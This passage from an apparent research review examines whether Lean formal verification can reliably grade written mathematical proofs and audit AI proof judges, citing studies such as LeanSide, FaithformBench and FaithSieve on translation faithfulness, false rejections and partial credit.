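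They then removed the statement judge in a test on 30 of the problems, using a single translation model. Without the judge, Lean certified 11 answers, and 5 were wrong. With it, Lean certified 19, and none was wrong. With only 19 certificates, the true error rate could still be as high as 15%, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the statement was faithful. The result is also weak evidence about university-level statements because the test used competition problems.

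OpenAI's October 2026 release provides a test of formal proof checking on real research. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

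Of 290 results, about 38 have Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code covered the whole conjecture.

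Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Most university problems should need far less because they use standard concepts. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to fill such gaps, but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

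### Does a valid Lean proof mean that the written proof is right?

Miranda's argument is strongest when solvers write their proofs in Lean. It is weaker for grading proofs written in prose, because a valid Lean proof of the theorem doesn't show that the solver's own proof is correct. Nearly all the theorems in QEDBench are known to be true, so an agent given a faithful Lean statement of one may find a valid proof whatever the solver wrote.

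A Lean proof tests the solver's argument only if it follows that argument, mistakes included. Jana and colleagues call this proof faithfulness and treat it as a separate requirement from faithfulness of the statement. Lean can't check either. They didn't measure proof faithfulness because they think no reliable test for it exists yet.

Translation models tend to fix errors as they translate. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) automatically altered valid reasoning steps and tested how eight systems translated them into Lean. All the models fine-tuned for translation often silently corrected errors by turning invalid steps into valid statements, while general-purpose models did so significantly less. In the integral example, the problem states that the convergence is uniform. A model that has read the problem could use that assumption in the Lean proof, and Lean would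 accept the proof even though the written version never used the assumption.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with students' proofs. Its system translates written proofs into Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language. In 23 sessions with students from an undergraduate linear algebra course, it checked 137 proofs. Experts found that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 wrong steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose, so the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. Lean rejected the statement, and the system revised it until it compiled, which removed the student's error.

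Even strong solvers can produce written explanations that don't fully match their formal proofs. K2-Horizon-7B solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad using Leang and colleagues' pipeline, and Lean verified the results. The researchers still found gaps between the explanations and the formal proofs, so they added another AI judge to look for incomplete explanations.

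### What does a failed translation show?

If no Lean proof is found, the mathematics may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have run out of time. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* that a missing proof shouldn't be treated as a correctness label. Leang and colleagues use an AI judge to decide whether the mathematics or the Lean code was at fault, so this step also relies on a model's judgment.

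If every failure counted as an error, Lean would reject many correct proofs. LeanSide reported an error in 11 of the students' 56 fully correct proofs and marked 4 more as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%. It rarely passed a flawed or incomplete proof.

Some rejected steps belonged to unusual strategies that the system's library of helper lemmas didn't cover. In other cases, students hadn't said what kind of object a variable was. For example, a student might write P = UΣV without giving the dimensions of the matrices, and the system could then treat the letters as real numbers. Sun's step-by-step judge failed similarly on unstated conventions. LeanSide uses fast, relatively weak models so students don't have to wait, and a slower system might reject fewer correct proofs.

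### Partial credit and skipped steps

Lean doesn't measure how close a proof is to being correct. A proof with one unproved step is incomplete, whether that step is a routine calculation or the main difficulty of the problem. An instructor who wants to give 0.75 for a good argument with an isolated mistake still has to judge how serious the mistake is.

Grading with Lean can also be too lenient for a course. If a student skips the step that an exercise is meant to test, an automated prover may fill it in. To address this, Guo and colleagues give the prover lemmas that match items in the grading rubric. If the prover needs more than two of them to complete a student's argument, LeanSide treats the argument as incomplete. People still have to decide which lemmas belong to the rubric, and therefore what a student may leave out.

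Explaining a mistake is also a separate task. Experts judged that only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps correctly identified what was wrong. Lean often flagged a small technical detail that the student wouldn't have thought needed a proof.

### Using Lean to check and train AI judges

Lean could help audit a judge of written proofs even if it can't replace one. Auditors could take proofs the judge had passed, translate individual steps into Lean, and try to prove the negation of each. If they can disprove a necessary step, and the translation is faithful, the judge has accepted a flawed proof. Counting these cases would give a lower bound on the judge's false acceptances.

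It would be only a minimum because Lean can't refute a true claim that the writer failed to justify. On the alternating permutations problem, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asserted a version of the result without proving it. If that version was true, Lean could only confirm it, but the expert gave the proof 0.25. A judge trained only on errors that Lean can refute might therefore learn to overlook missing arguments, which AI judges already tend to miss.

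Lean proofs could also be a source of training data. A model could translate a valid formal proof into ordinary language, then do the same for a version with a planted error that Lean can refute. Jana and colleagues note that models translate from Lean into ordinary language far more accurately than in the other direction. The model might still correct the planted error as it translates, and planted errors may differ from those that solvers make.

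The closest work at university level is *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The system splits a written proof into small steps and translates the suspicious ones into Lean. A model then scores whether each translation keeps the original assumptions and conclusion. If it does, a prover tries to prove the step or its negation, and the result counts as inconclusive if it can prove neither. The system combines this evidence with a language model's reading of the proof to reach a verdict.

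On 200 proofs in subjects such as topology, algebra and real analysis, the system distinguished valid proofs from flawed ones 92.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly. The system also found the exact first error, or correctly reported none, in 84.5% of the proofs, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote all the proofs, so their errors may be easier to find than those of current solvers.

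A separate test on 350 olympiad proofs shows how much depends on faithful translation.

| Version of the system, using GPT-5.4 | Valid or flawed, correctly judged |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.7% |
| Without the Lean and numerical checks | 88.0% |
| With looser checks on whether translations are faithful | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 judging the proof directly | 88.3% |

The formal and numerical checks evidently produced most of the gain, but only when the system filtered out unfaithful translations. With looser filtering, the system did no better than GPT-5.4 alone.

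Wang and colleagues used Lean as evidence for individual verdicts, but experts labeled the test proofs. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean checks as a training signal without human labels, but it checks answers to questions, not written proofs. No published study appears to have used labels from Lean to train or audit a judge of university-level written proofs.
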